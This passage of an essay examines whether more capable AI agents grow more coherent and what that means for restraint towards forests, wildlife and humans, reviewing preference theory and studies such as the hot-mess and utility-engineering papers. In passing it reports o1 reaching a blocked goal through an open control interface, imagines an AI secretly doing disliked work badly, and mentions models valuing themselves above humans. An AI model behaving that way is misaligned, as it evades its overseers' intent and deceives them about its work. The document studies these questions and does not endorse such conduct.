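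That guarantee requires a very wide gap. If some mine is rich enough that the AI prefers it to the forest, the AI can rank that mine against both the forest and every other mine. The options then no longer fall into two separate groups, so this particular theorem does not apply. Most people who hesitate between a forest and a mine probably have a narrower gap.

Petersen describes a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have set off towards the water. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that this open choice offers little reassurance, because such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences. If an AI settles on the mine in its first minute, it will dig up the valley even though it could have chosen otherwise.

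### Vetoes and bargains

Wentworth had earlier explained how incomplete preferences could arise. He compared a single agent to a committee of smaller ones, each with its own utility function and a veto. If one member prefers pepperoni pizza and another prefers mushroom, the committee will keep whichever it has, because one of them will veto a swap. From outside, it looks like an agent with a strong status-quo bias. No one can pump money out of it, since it accepts a trade only if no member loses. He argued that financial markets are similar, because the market as a whole has no utility function, though each trader does, and the market still isn't easy to exploit.

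This is the best model so far of how slack within a single mind might protect a forest. Suppose one part of a landowner wants forest and another wants ore, and each can veto a change. The first part blocks a mine if the land is forest, and the second blocks replanting if the land is a mine, so the vetoes protect whatever is already there. If the owner could swap a forest for a mine and then swap the mine for a larger forest, the forest part might veto the first swap and so never get the larger forest.

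In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell reconsidered this picture. They argued that an agent's parts can often gain by agreeing in advance to accept some trades that one of them would otherwise veto, and that such agreements tend to make the agent's preferences complete.

Suppose the landowner has two valleys. The first is forest, with rich ore underneath and little wildlife. The second is a poor mine that would make excellent habitat if someone restored it. The forest part of the owner values the first valley as forest at 2 and the second at 5. The mining part values the first as a mine at 5 and the second at 2. Whichever part doesn't get a valley gets nothing from it. The possible plans are:

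| Plan | Value to the forest part | Value to the mining part |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both valleys as they are | 2 | 2 |
| Mine both | 0 | 7 |
| Have forest in both | 7 | 0 |
| Mine the first and restore the second | 5 | 5 |

If the owner considers one valley at a time, one part or the other vetoes every proposal and nothing changes. Both parts would do better if they agreed to give each valley to whichever part values it more. An owner who keeps to that agreement maximizes the sum of the two columns, and so has complete preferences. This kind of pressure doesn't require a broker, because the agent loses out whenever its parts block each other.

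Thornley replied that an agent can collect these gains while keeping its gaps. It only has to compare whole plans and reject any that is worse for one part and no better for the other. In the table, this rule removes the first plan and leaves the other three. An agent that can't look ahead will miss such gains, but it won't notice, so it has no reason to change.

Wentworth answered that real agents often look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley responded that such agents can attach probabilities to the offers and compare plans in the same way. But he conceded that a designer who can see ahead might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences before switching it on. He also conceded that an agent with a gap may not mind if someone fills it, since it doesn't regard what it would do afterwards as any worse.

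In the two-valley example, immunity to money pumps does not determine whether an agent conserves forest. Thornley's agent may keep forest in both valleys or mine both, and its preferences require neither. Wentworth and Lorell's agent, which is fully coherent, mines the first valley and restores the second, so it is the only one of the two certain to leave a forest standing. Without the part that wants forest, though, either agent's best plan would be to mine both valleys.

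## Why would more capable agents become more coherent?

An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources on its own, even though few people will be in a position to run a money pump on it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this waste might lead to greater coherence: the agent may repair itself, its makers may produce a more consistent version, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. Which of these happens matters for other species, because an agent, its makers and its rivals don't all have the same reasons to object to leaving a forest unused.

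### Repairing oneself

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program would want to make itself rational, because inconsistent choices waste resources it could use for its goals. Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program then switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access, although $5 would have bought access all day.

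Someone who saw only these purchases could invent a taste that explains them, just as Shah could invent a utility function for a twitching robot. But if the program really wants its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change itself, if it can notice the problem and is able to change.

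Grace compares such cases to two parked cars. The couple in one car are enjoying sitting there. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. A forest that survives only because two parts of its owner disagree is like the second car.

The forest is safer if its owner values it, but inconsistently. Grace expects a repaired agent to resemble the original with less conflict. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to lose interest in balls and want something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin.

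Suppose a landowner values a hectare of old forest at $10,000 on some days and $15,000 on others. A developer who keeps offering $11,000 will eventually ask on a $10,000 day and get the land, and nobody can put the old trees back. If the owner settles on $12,000, they will always refuse that offer. But they will now always accept a single offer of $14,000, which they would previously have refused on $15,000 days. Self-repair could therefore help or harm the forest, but it gives the owner no reason to start valuing the forest at nothing.

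An incoherent agent may not even know which repair to make. For the landowner in the previous section, whose preferences ran in a circle, any repair would save the broker's fees. But by the owner's present preferences, putting logging first looks better than putting the forest first, putting farming first looks better still, and putting the forest first looks better than putting farming first. Grace suggests that what an agent does about its inconsistencies will depend on its design, and doubts that there is always a correct way to fix them.

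The pressure towards self-repair can't be overwhelming, since humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Grace notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles much like the ones about the prospecting licence. She adds that humans may be a poor guide to machines, which could find it easier to repair themselves. Inconsistency may also have helped humans, because hypocrisy can be useful to social animals.

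In the comments on Grace's post, Rohin Shah accepted that the argument works for agents that already care about something reasonably simple, but he doubted that being intelligent leads an agent to care about anything. He thought a superintelligent expert system might not, and questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did. Grace replied that an agent can have goals weakly, meaning that something draws it towards certain outcomes at least some of the time. Self-repair could turn such an agent into one that pursues those outcomes consistently. She thought the pressure to become coherent probably disappears for agents with no goals at all, and did not know how strong it was for the rest. Shah agreed with her reply.

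Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a video game, who dies when the points run out. Someone could prove theorems about such games, such as that having more points is always good, but a doctor could not learn from them what health is. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that health points would still be a great advance if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted this, but thought that anyone who tried to design an artificial liver to maximize its health points would overlook its cells and tissues.

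Ngo's objection doesn't affect the gym membership example much, because anyone can see, without knowing the program's utility function, that it wasted a dollar. It is a stronger objection to confident predictions about what an AI would be like after removing every inconsistency. Those predictions require identifying the preferences inside a real system, which Ngo says nobody understands how to do.

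### What developers reward

Developers may make AI systems more consistent even if the systems would never do so themselves. In his 2024 essay comparing an AI to Bernard Arnault, Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers no one. OpenAI would consider this a failure and build another AI. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on. Easygoing AIs may well exist, but companies would keep replacing them with more profitable ones.

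Yudkowsky also argues that training on hard problems produces persistence. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. It learned to notice errors, back up and try other approaches. In one test of its hacking skills, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake. It then started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret text the model was looking for.

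Yudkowsky thinks that developers would find it hard to get problem-solving without persistence. The chess program Stockfish defends every pawn because it searches for winning moves, not because it values pawns. A programmer could write a more complicated version that gave pawns away once a win was certain. Similarly, developers might train a model to work hard on ordinary problems and never do anything strange. Yudkowsky allows that this might work on problems similar to those in training, as long as the model was not smart enough to reflect on what its developers had done to it.

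Some commenters made a related argument in 2026 under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post about an attempt to measure incoherence in AI models. One found it ridiculous to suggest that AIs might become less coherent as they improve, since companies are so eager for systems that can stay on track for longer. Another said that a data centre full of geniuses would have to work well together on long projects to get anything useful done.

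This is probably the most immediate of the three pressures, but staying on track differs from having coherent preferences, and neither requires an AI to take everything it can. An AI that looked after numbats could persistently mend the fence and track down the last fox. Whether training preserves restraint depends on what the developers reward. If they reward a farming AI only for the size of its harvest, training will tend to remove any habit of leaving hedgerows alone. If they count a ploughed-up hedgerow as a failure, training will make the AI more reliable at protecting hedgerows. Such an AI would spare something its developers don't care about only if it had learned to do so from something other than the reward.

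An AI that is easily satisfied might also create one that isn't. Suppose a gardening AI accepts any plan that it expects to produce at least 50 kilos of vegetables. It could weed the beds itself and get 50 kilos, or build a robot that grows as many vegetables as possible and get 500. The robot would drive the hedgehog out of the far corner. But both plans meet the 50-kilo target, so the target gives the AI no reason to rule out the robot. If the AI also dislikes effort, it may prefer to build the robot.

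For this reason Yudkowsky considers an agent that is content with "enough" to be unstable, and he adds that it might rewrite its own code to be less lazy. The example shows only that an agent with a modest goal might build a maximizer. Whether it does depends on what else it cares about. If the gardening AI valued the hedgehog even slightly, it would have a reason to choose weeding, or to give the robot different instructions.

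### Rivals who spend nothing on restraint

Even if an agent kept its modest goals, it could lose to agents without such goals. The economist Robin Hanson, in *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), called the present a rare period in which people are rich enough to keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. He expected competition to end it eventually. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the writer Scott Alexander described how this could happen. When many parties compete for the same thing, one can often gain an advantage by sacrificing something else it values. The others then have to make the same sacrifice or fall behind. They could easily sacrifice conservation this way.

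*Agency and Coherence* makes a similar argument about coherence itself, using simple replicators that copy themselves and respond to their surroundings by reflex. Some go in circles, or take a wasteful route when another would get them to the same place more reliably. Those that never double back are more likely to reach the conditions they need, so they become more common. Incoherent replicators then face more pressure, because coherent rivals have a reason to exploit them, whereas lifeless surroundings trap them only by accident.

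Selection of this kind would remove restraint as well as waste. A replicator that always left half its food untouched would never double back and could have perfectly consistent reflexes, but it would still leave fewer copies than one that ate everything. Competition is therefore more dangerous to restraint than self-repair is, because it threatens restraint that an agent has chosen as well as restraint that results from confusion.

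How dangerous it is depends on what the restraint costs. Suppose two AIs are equally skilled and reinvest everything they have, except that one spends a share *s* of its resources in each round on sparing humans or other species. After *n* rounds it will be (1 − *s*)ⁿ times the size of its rival. If *s* is small, it will take about 0.69/*s* rounds to fall to half the rival's size:

| Share spent on restraint | Rounds until half the rival's size |
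|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 0.2%, about what humans spend on conservation | 350 |
| One in a million | 690,000 |
| One in a billion | 690 million |

Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would add at most a billionth to an AI's resources. Selection against sparing them would therefore be extremely weak. Even if the disadvantage compounded daily, an AI that spared humans would take almost two million years to fall to half the size of a rival that killed them. Ordinary luck or a slight difference in skill would matter far more.

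But Christiano's figure is plausible only for an AI that has already spread well beyond Earth. While AIs were still competing for land and power stations on Earth, an AI that spared humans might give up 10% of its resources in every round of competition, which would leave it about half the size of its rival after seven rounds. A patient AI could try to avoid this by competing as hard as it could first and helping others later. That might preserve its values, but it would not help anyone who died in the meantime.

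The AIs could also agree to spend the same share of their resources on restraint, so that neither falls behind. Whaling governments could likewise all stop hunting sei whales without giving one another an advantage. AIs might find such agreements easier than governments do if they could inspect each other's programs to check for cheating. But they would still need to want the same things spared, because two AIs that cared nothing for humans could just as easily agree on how to divide up the Earth.

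### Capable without being tidy

These pressures don't guarantee that more capable agents will be more coherent overall. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that people were using "coherence" to mean two things that can change in opposite directions. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. "Absolute coherence" is how much the agent can bring together at all. Neither is quite the same as having preferences that fit an expected-utility function.

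The participant pointed out that an infant has perhaps five actions and uses them well to get fed when hungry and to sleep when sleepy. An adult can do vastly more, but most of what an adult does is harder to see as serving a particular purpose. Google is more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, and probably less well coordinated. Suppose a firm of ten people wastes 5% of its work on internal confusion, and a firm of 100,000 wastes 40%. The large firm has much lower relative coherence, but it still gets the useful work of 60,000 people, while the small one gets the work of 9.5.

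New abilities can lower relative coherence directly. Someone who reads a mathematics textbook quickly may learn to solve its problems without seeing how the theorems connect to anything else they know. They are better at mathematics, but their knowledge is less coherent. People also take up new activities, such as acrobatics, without fitting them into the rest of their lives. The participant saw no good argument that all of an agent's projects must eventually contribute to one grand project.

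This is little comfort to anyone living beside a stronger agent. A nematode, a tiny worm, may be better coordinated internally than a human, but a young civilization of orcas would be far safer living beside nematodes than beside humans. The participant expected that creating human-level AI any time soon would be a disaster, whether or not the AI was internally disorganized. An agent's total amount of coherence makes it dangerous, and that amount can be large even when many internal conflicts remain unresolved.

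Another participant explained that a capable agent might choose to leave inconsistencies unresolved because repairing them takes effort it could spend on what it wants. Suppose fixing an inconsistency would take ten days and make an agent 5% more productive. The agent would need 200 days of work to make up the lost time, so an agent with only a month of work ahead shouldn't bother. The participant made an exception for agents with unlimited goals, which have more reason to make repairs early. If that is right, the agents that repair themselves most will be those that were already closest to being resource maximizers, and an agent with modest goals may stay fairly inconsistent.

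In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2023) goes further and doubts that intelligent systems tend towards pursuing one fixed utility function at all. Fear, play and friendship presumably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but mammals seem to value them for their own sake. DragonGod expects training to produce similar results in AI, with many values that each influence decisions in certain situations, and asks those who disagree for examples of systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater size.

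One commenter thought such agents would still resolve the conflicts they noticed among things they cared about, but would not want to become utility maximizers in every respect, since that would mean changing themselves in ways their existing preferences opposed. DragonGod asked another commenter whether they would take a pill that made them maximize a single, simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, because they would expect to lose friends, hobbies or principles the function left out.

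A further reply was that agents can leave their own minds alone and still build a maximizer that is much more single-minded than they are, as humans may be doing now. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a competent utility maximizer, because developers find capable systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. The reply was that this could change within a few years. In principle, someone could always put a capable mind inside a loop that scores its plans and picks the best one, although for most goals this would be a very bad idea.

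The possibility that an incoherent AI might build a maximizer is a better reason to worry than the idea that every mind will make its own values coherent. But such an AI would face the same problem as human developers, because the new system might destroy things its creator valued. An AI that cared about forests would have reason to be careful, unless it was racing rivals that weren't.

### A hundred fields

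Suppose an AI runs an estate of 100 equally good fields. It farms 80 and deliberately keeps five as a reserve. Two parts of it disagree about another ten, so it keeps clearing and replanting them. It has forgotten the last five, which have gone wild.

If the AI repairs itself, it will stop wasting work on the ten disputed fields and notice the five it had forgotten. Dividing these 15 fields in the same proportions as the rest would give about 14 to farming and one to the reserve. The wild area would shrink from ten fields to about six, because wildlife would lose the fields the AI had forgotten but keep the ones it had set aside on purpose.

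Developers would also put those six fields at risk if they rewarded the AI only for its crops, but they could protect the fields by rewarding it for keeping the reserve. Competition would threaten the reserve much more slowly, because the reserve lowers the estate's income but doesn't use up its land. A neighbouring estate of the same size with no reserve would earn about 6% more each year. Suppose both reinvest everything in more land, the neighbour grows by 5% a year, and the AI keeps 6% of any new land as reserve. The AI's estate would then grow by 4.7% a year and take about 240 years to fall to half its neighbour's size. The reserve would be safe from this competition if the neighbours agreed to keep one as well.

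## Are more capable people and AI systems more coherent?

If self-repair, training and competition all push agents towards coherence, today's most capable agents should also be the most coherent. Researchers have looked for this pattern in people, animals and language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text). Their results conflict, partly because they have used "coherent" to mean different things.

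### Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested how consistently people in the Netherlands choose and whether more consistent people are richer. 1,182 adults each solved 25 budgeting problems online. In each problem, they divided a budget between points in two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. Points usually cost more in one account than in the other, and the prices changed with each problem.

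Suppose the budget buys 100 points in account X, 50 in account Y, or any mixture in between. Someone takes 20 in X and 40 in Y, although 40 in X and 20 in Y would have left a fifth of the budget unspent. When the prices are reversed, the same person takes 40 in X and 20 in Y, although the first mixture is now cheaper. The person rejected the cheaper mixture both times, so no ranking of the two mixtures fits both choices if the person prefers more points to fewer. The contradiction would disappear if both budgets were 20% smaller, so the person scores 0.8 out of 1.

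The average consistency score was 0.881. Subjects with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than those with low incomes, well-educated subjects scored 2.6 points higher than less educated ones, and young subjects scored 5.1 points higher than old ones. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person who managed their money scored one standard deviation higher, even after the economists controlled for income, education and family circumstances.

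This is modest support for the idea that capable people are more coherent. The education gap is only about a fifth of the average shortfall of 12 points, so even if schooling causes the gap, it leaves most of the inconsistency in place. The test is also weaker than it sounds, because a perfect score requires only a complete and transitive ranking, and someone could get one and still break the independence axiom. A subject who put every point into account X in all 25 problems, as 29 people nearly did, would also get a perfect score, despite often buying the more expensive points for no reason.

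The experiment can't show whether consistent people take more, because the software accepted only choices that used up the whole budget. Participants couldn't leave a few points behind, the way a forester might leave a few trees.

### Chimpanzees and the last apple

Comparisons between species seem to show the opposite pattern. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. People tend to reject low offers as unfair. Jensen, Call and Tomasello adapted the game for chimpanzees in 2007. According to Zilhão in *Cognition and Rationality*, the chimpanzees accepted almost any offer above zero, as a player who cared only about the reward would.

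In 2013 the psychologist Keith Stanovich used results like these to argue that animals with simpler minds can obey the axioms of rational choice more easily. Humans respond to more of the context. For example, a guest who takes an apple from a full bowl may leave the last one, which looks like preferring an apple to nothing and then nothing to an apple. Humans also judge their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish not to want it, and which desire wins can change from day to day.

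The smoker really is in conflict, but the guest's two choices fit a single ranking once we count politeness among the things the guest wants. The same goes for someone who refuses an unfair offer. Leaving the last apple is an act of restraint, but an observer who assumed that guests want only fruit would put it down to confusion, and might predict that a more coherent guest would empty the bowl.

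Zilhão denies that humans are an exception, because experimenters have found inconsistent preferences in animals too. Some of these may make biological sense. A bird might prefer berries when it is hungry and seeds when it is full, which would look inconsistent if its choices were pooled. Researchers can often make such choices consistent by redefining what the animal is maximizing, but Zilhão warns that the explanation becomes trivial if they do this every time. Rohin Shah's utility function for a twitching robot is the extreme case of this. The animal evidence therefore doesn't show that coherence rises or falls with intelligence.

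### Ranking sixty entities

The best-known evidence that coherence falls as capability rises is a small survey from 2023. Sohl-Dickstein asked four scientists to list 60 entities, including machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five other scientists ranked the entities by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence. None of them knew what he expected to find. On average, entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, and this held separately for living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models.

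The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed widely. This may be partly because the instructions explained coherence with three questions: how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function, how well it matched a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

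Readers pointed out that these questions can have different answers. A thermostat does well on all three. A parent who divides a salary sensibly between rent, piano lessons and charity undermines none of these aims, but a rater might still mark the parent down for having no single purpose. Someone who makes the same resolution every January and abandons it every February is incoherent in a more damaging way, because the person's efforts cancel out. A low ranking could mean either that an entity wants many things or that its actions work against each other, and only the second would waste resources that a more coherent agent could use.

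Sohl-Dickstein also raises the possibility that raters understand clever animals less well. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that puzzle us. He calls the survey a pilot, and he is right to be cautious because the raters were few and like-minded.

Even if the raters were right, their answers would give little reason to think weaker species are safe. In an online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader pointed out that the reassuring conclusion assumes a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently. The comparison between nematodes and humans counts against this assumption, and Sohl-Dickstein himself notes that an entity may become more effective overall while using a smaller share of its abilities coherently.

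### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Sohl-Dickstein and others then tried to replace the raters' impressions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, gave language models the same task many times and asked whether they failed in the same way each time. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

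Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. Suppose an AI is supposed to order ten fence posts for a numbat reserve:

| Posts ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
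| 10 or 18, equally often | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The AI that always orders 14 is the most coherent by this measure. The one that orders 9 or 11 does the job best but rates as completely incoherent, because the measure depends only on the kind of error, not the amount.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are much weaker than today's best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems where a model's fix had to pass automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. The models usually attempted each item at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the split that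 works with probabilities.

Their clearest result is that, for every model, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote more before answering. On the software problems, it rose with the number of actions. In one example of this incoherence, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, but Hägele and colleagues chose this safety question because it was among the most variable.

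Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To test this, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. This is some evidence against that explanation, but a critic suggests another: many questions have only one or two answers that can be defended briefly, while a long argument can make several look plausible. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

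The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Among Google's Gemma3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. Larger models still made fewer errors overall.

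In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If large AI systems develop in the same way, more of their failures will resemble industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

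Critics objected most strongly to this last step. A small model that misses the lowest point because it can't do the arithmetic isn't pursuing a wrong goal, so its bias is weak evidence about how a powerful AI's goals might go wrong. The measure could also count variation as incoherence when good players of some games vary their moves on purpose. For example, a poker player who bluffs at random intervals is harder to beat than one who never bluffs.

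Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured. In their revised summary, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still think that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, and that the finding about long tasks is robust.

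### A hedgerow as an error

Conflicting preferences and unreliable performance can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone. The AI with 100 fields kept clearing and replanting ten of them because two of its parts disagreed, and it had forgotten another five. Both problems would add to its variance if its treatment of the fields changed from one trial to the next. One critic of the hot-mess paper suggested separating such cases by repeating the important information just before the model decides. If the model then behaves differently, it had probably lost track of something; otherwise, the problem may lie in its values. Such a reminder would make the AI deal with the five forgotten fields but would not resolve the disagreement over the other ten.

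Whether restraint counts as an error depends on the target. Suppose a company wants every hedgerow on a farm cleared, and its AI spares some on some days. Sparing a hedgerow is then an error, and these errors are mostly variance because they differ from day to day. If the AI spares the same hedgerow every time, the error is bias. If it clears everything, it makes no error. So an AI can have low error because its developers have trained all the restraint out of it.

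Hägele and colleagues recognize this danger. They split bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training goal, and the gap between that goal and what the developers intended. The first gap should shrink as models become more capable, so wherever the goal was badly chosen, most of the remaining bias should come from the second. The researchers didn't think their own tasks had this problem, but it is the most important one for a forest next to a farm whose AI is rewarded only for the farm's crops.

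### Five hundred states of the world

Other researchers have measured preferences more directly and found that coherence increased with scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B".

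They repeated each comparison, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each option won. Then they looked for a set of values that would explain the results. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average value μ and some random variation σ, and the probability that a language model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If a standing forest has an average value of 1, a mine has 0, and both have a σ of 0.5, the forest should win about 92% of the time. The better such values predict comparisons that weren't used to calculate them, the more the language model behaves as though it had a utility function.

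Larger models did better on this test. They also had fewer circular preferences. For the largest models, under 1% of randomly chosen triples contained a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose between each pair at random. The researchers could also predict the values better from the internal activity of larger models.

Consistent rankings are only part of coherence, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the value of a gamble was closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. This also held when a model had to work out the probabilities itself, for example when it compared an election whose result was uncertain with victories by particular candidates. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI systems become more coherent in the decision-theoretic sense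 as they become more capable.

This method's most important weakness for Elliott Thornley's argument is that forced choice hides incomplete preferences. An AI that could not rank a forest against a mine would still have to pick a letter. If it always picked the forest out of habit, it would look decisive, and Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that preferences are complete. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option could distinguish a real preference from such a habit. Averaging over both orders can also make a model look indifferent when it is ignoring the options, because a model that always answered "A" would choose the forest half the time and the mine half the time.

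The models' behaviour also matched their rankings less well on open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. Even the largest models named their highest-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time.

### Patience that runs out

One result in the same study goes against the general trend. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of one to 60 months. Larger models' answers more closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate is high for short delays and lower for long ones. People also discount this way, but an agent with constant preferences would apply the same rate to every year, as the whale owners did.

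Suppose a forest's owner divides the value of any payment *n* months away by 1 + 0.1*n*. The timber would fetch $1,000 in a year or $1,080 a month later. Today the owner values these at about $455 and $470, and so plans to wait the extra month. After a year, the choice is between $1,000 now and $1,080 in a month, which the owner now values at only $982, so the owner sells. This incoherent reversal harms the forest. With a constant and low enough discount rate, the owner would have kept the trees standing for at least that month.

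Mazeika and colleagues see the trend as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. They may be right, but the trend also means the models didn't become more coherent in every way at once.

### Lives, goats and whales

The method can compare quantities of different things, including people from different countries and animals of different species. For each good, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

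U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where *N* is the number of units, and *a* and *b* depend on the good. They could then work out how much of one good a model treated as equal to some amount of another, using a single good, such as goats, as the common measure. Suppose a model's curve were 2 ln(N) + 10 for people and 2 ln(N) + 6 for gorillas. It would then treat one human life as equal to about 7.4 gorillas.

Some of the real exchange rates were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny valuing one country's people above another's, so a model's answer to a general question can conflict with its coherent answers to hundreds of specific ones.

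The shape of the curves matters more for restraint than any single exchange rate. If value is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one gorilla to two is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This resembles the answers of the Atlanta shoppers, who offered little more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. Valuing animals this way could protect the last members of a species, though it seems callous when large numbers are at stake.

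The whale owner with a 10% discount rate and free hunting killed every whale despite valuing each at $400 a year. If each doubling of the population were worth $700,000 a year instead, the owner would stop at about 2,000 whales, because each whale becomes more valuable as the others disappear. If a doubling were worth only $700 a year, the owner would stop at about two, too few to save the species. All these owners are coherent, so whether an AI's preferences become more consistent matters less than how much it values the first few thousand whales.

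Greater coherence did not bring a general preference for power either. Mazeika and colleagues labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. The models moderately favoured non-coercive power, but this preference did not increase with model size. Larger models tended to reject coercive power more strongly, though some capable ones did not. The models were only answering questions, and might act differently if they could actually gain power. Still, a resource maximizer that answered honestly would not have ranked the outcomes this way.

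### Can a predictor of words have transitive preferences?

The philosopher Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of scale could make a language model fully coherent across separate conversations. A language model calculates how likely each word is to come next, then picks the most likely one or samples among the likely ones, whereas an agent that maximizes expected utility picks whatever it expects to be best. Goldstein argues that these ways of choosing differ enough to guarantee contradictions.

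The simplest case concerns beliefs. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 40% probability when asked if a forest will burn this year, and 40% when asked if loggers will clear it instead. Only one of these can happen, so the model gives "yes" 80% when asked if either will. If it always picks the most likely word, it will answer no to the first two questions and yes to the third. These answers contradict each other, even though the probabilities inside the model are consistent. According to Goldstein, choices between actions have a similar problem, so a model will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

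This is compatible with the finding that cycles were rare, since a model can have a few circular preferences among thousands of sensible ones. Goldstein also concedes that the argument may not apply within a single conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers and stick to them. An AI that ran an estate over one long conversation could then be coherent throughout it, but might have different preferences in the next one.

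Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI, but this seems a weak defence. Adam Bales's point about exploitation applies too, since anyone who controls what the AI wants has easier ways to stop it. The AI could also avoid being money-pumped by keeping a record of its past trades.

### Acting against one's own judgement

Coherent answers don't guarantee that a model will act on them. An AI could rank a living whale above its carcass in every comparison but still hunt whales when it has a task to finish. Its answers would fit a utility function but poorly predict what it would spare.

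Unreliable work can also hide a consistent preference. An AI that objects to clearing forests might secretly do that work badly every time. Its developers would call it unreliable, but its behaviour could fit a single set of preferences. By the hot-mess measure, this steady shortfall would be bias.

### What the measurements can show about restraint

The main studies measured different things:

| Study | What counted as coherent | Trend with capability | What it can show about restraint |
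|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Choices that fit one ranking | Slightly higher with education and income | Nothing, since people had to use the whole budget |
| Sohl-Dickstein | Raters' impressions of consistent goals and little self-sabotage | Lower | Nothing directly, since nobody rated what the entities took or spared |
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors that repeat from one attempt to the next | Mixed with model size, lower with longer reasoning | Something, if the target includes what should be spared |
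| Mazeika and colleagues | Answers that fit a utility function | Higher with model size | How a model values living things, but not how it would treat them |

A language model could become more coherent in its preferences while its errors become less consistent. For example, it might always prefer the forest to the mine and make fewer mistakes in managing the forest, but the mistakes it still made would differ each time. It would protect the forest better than an AI that reliably preferred the mine.

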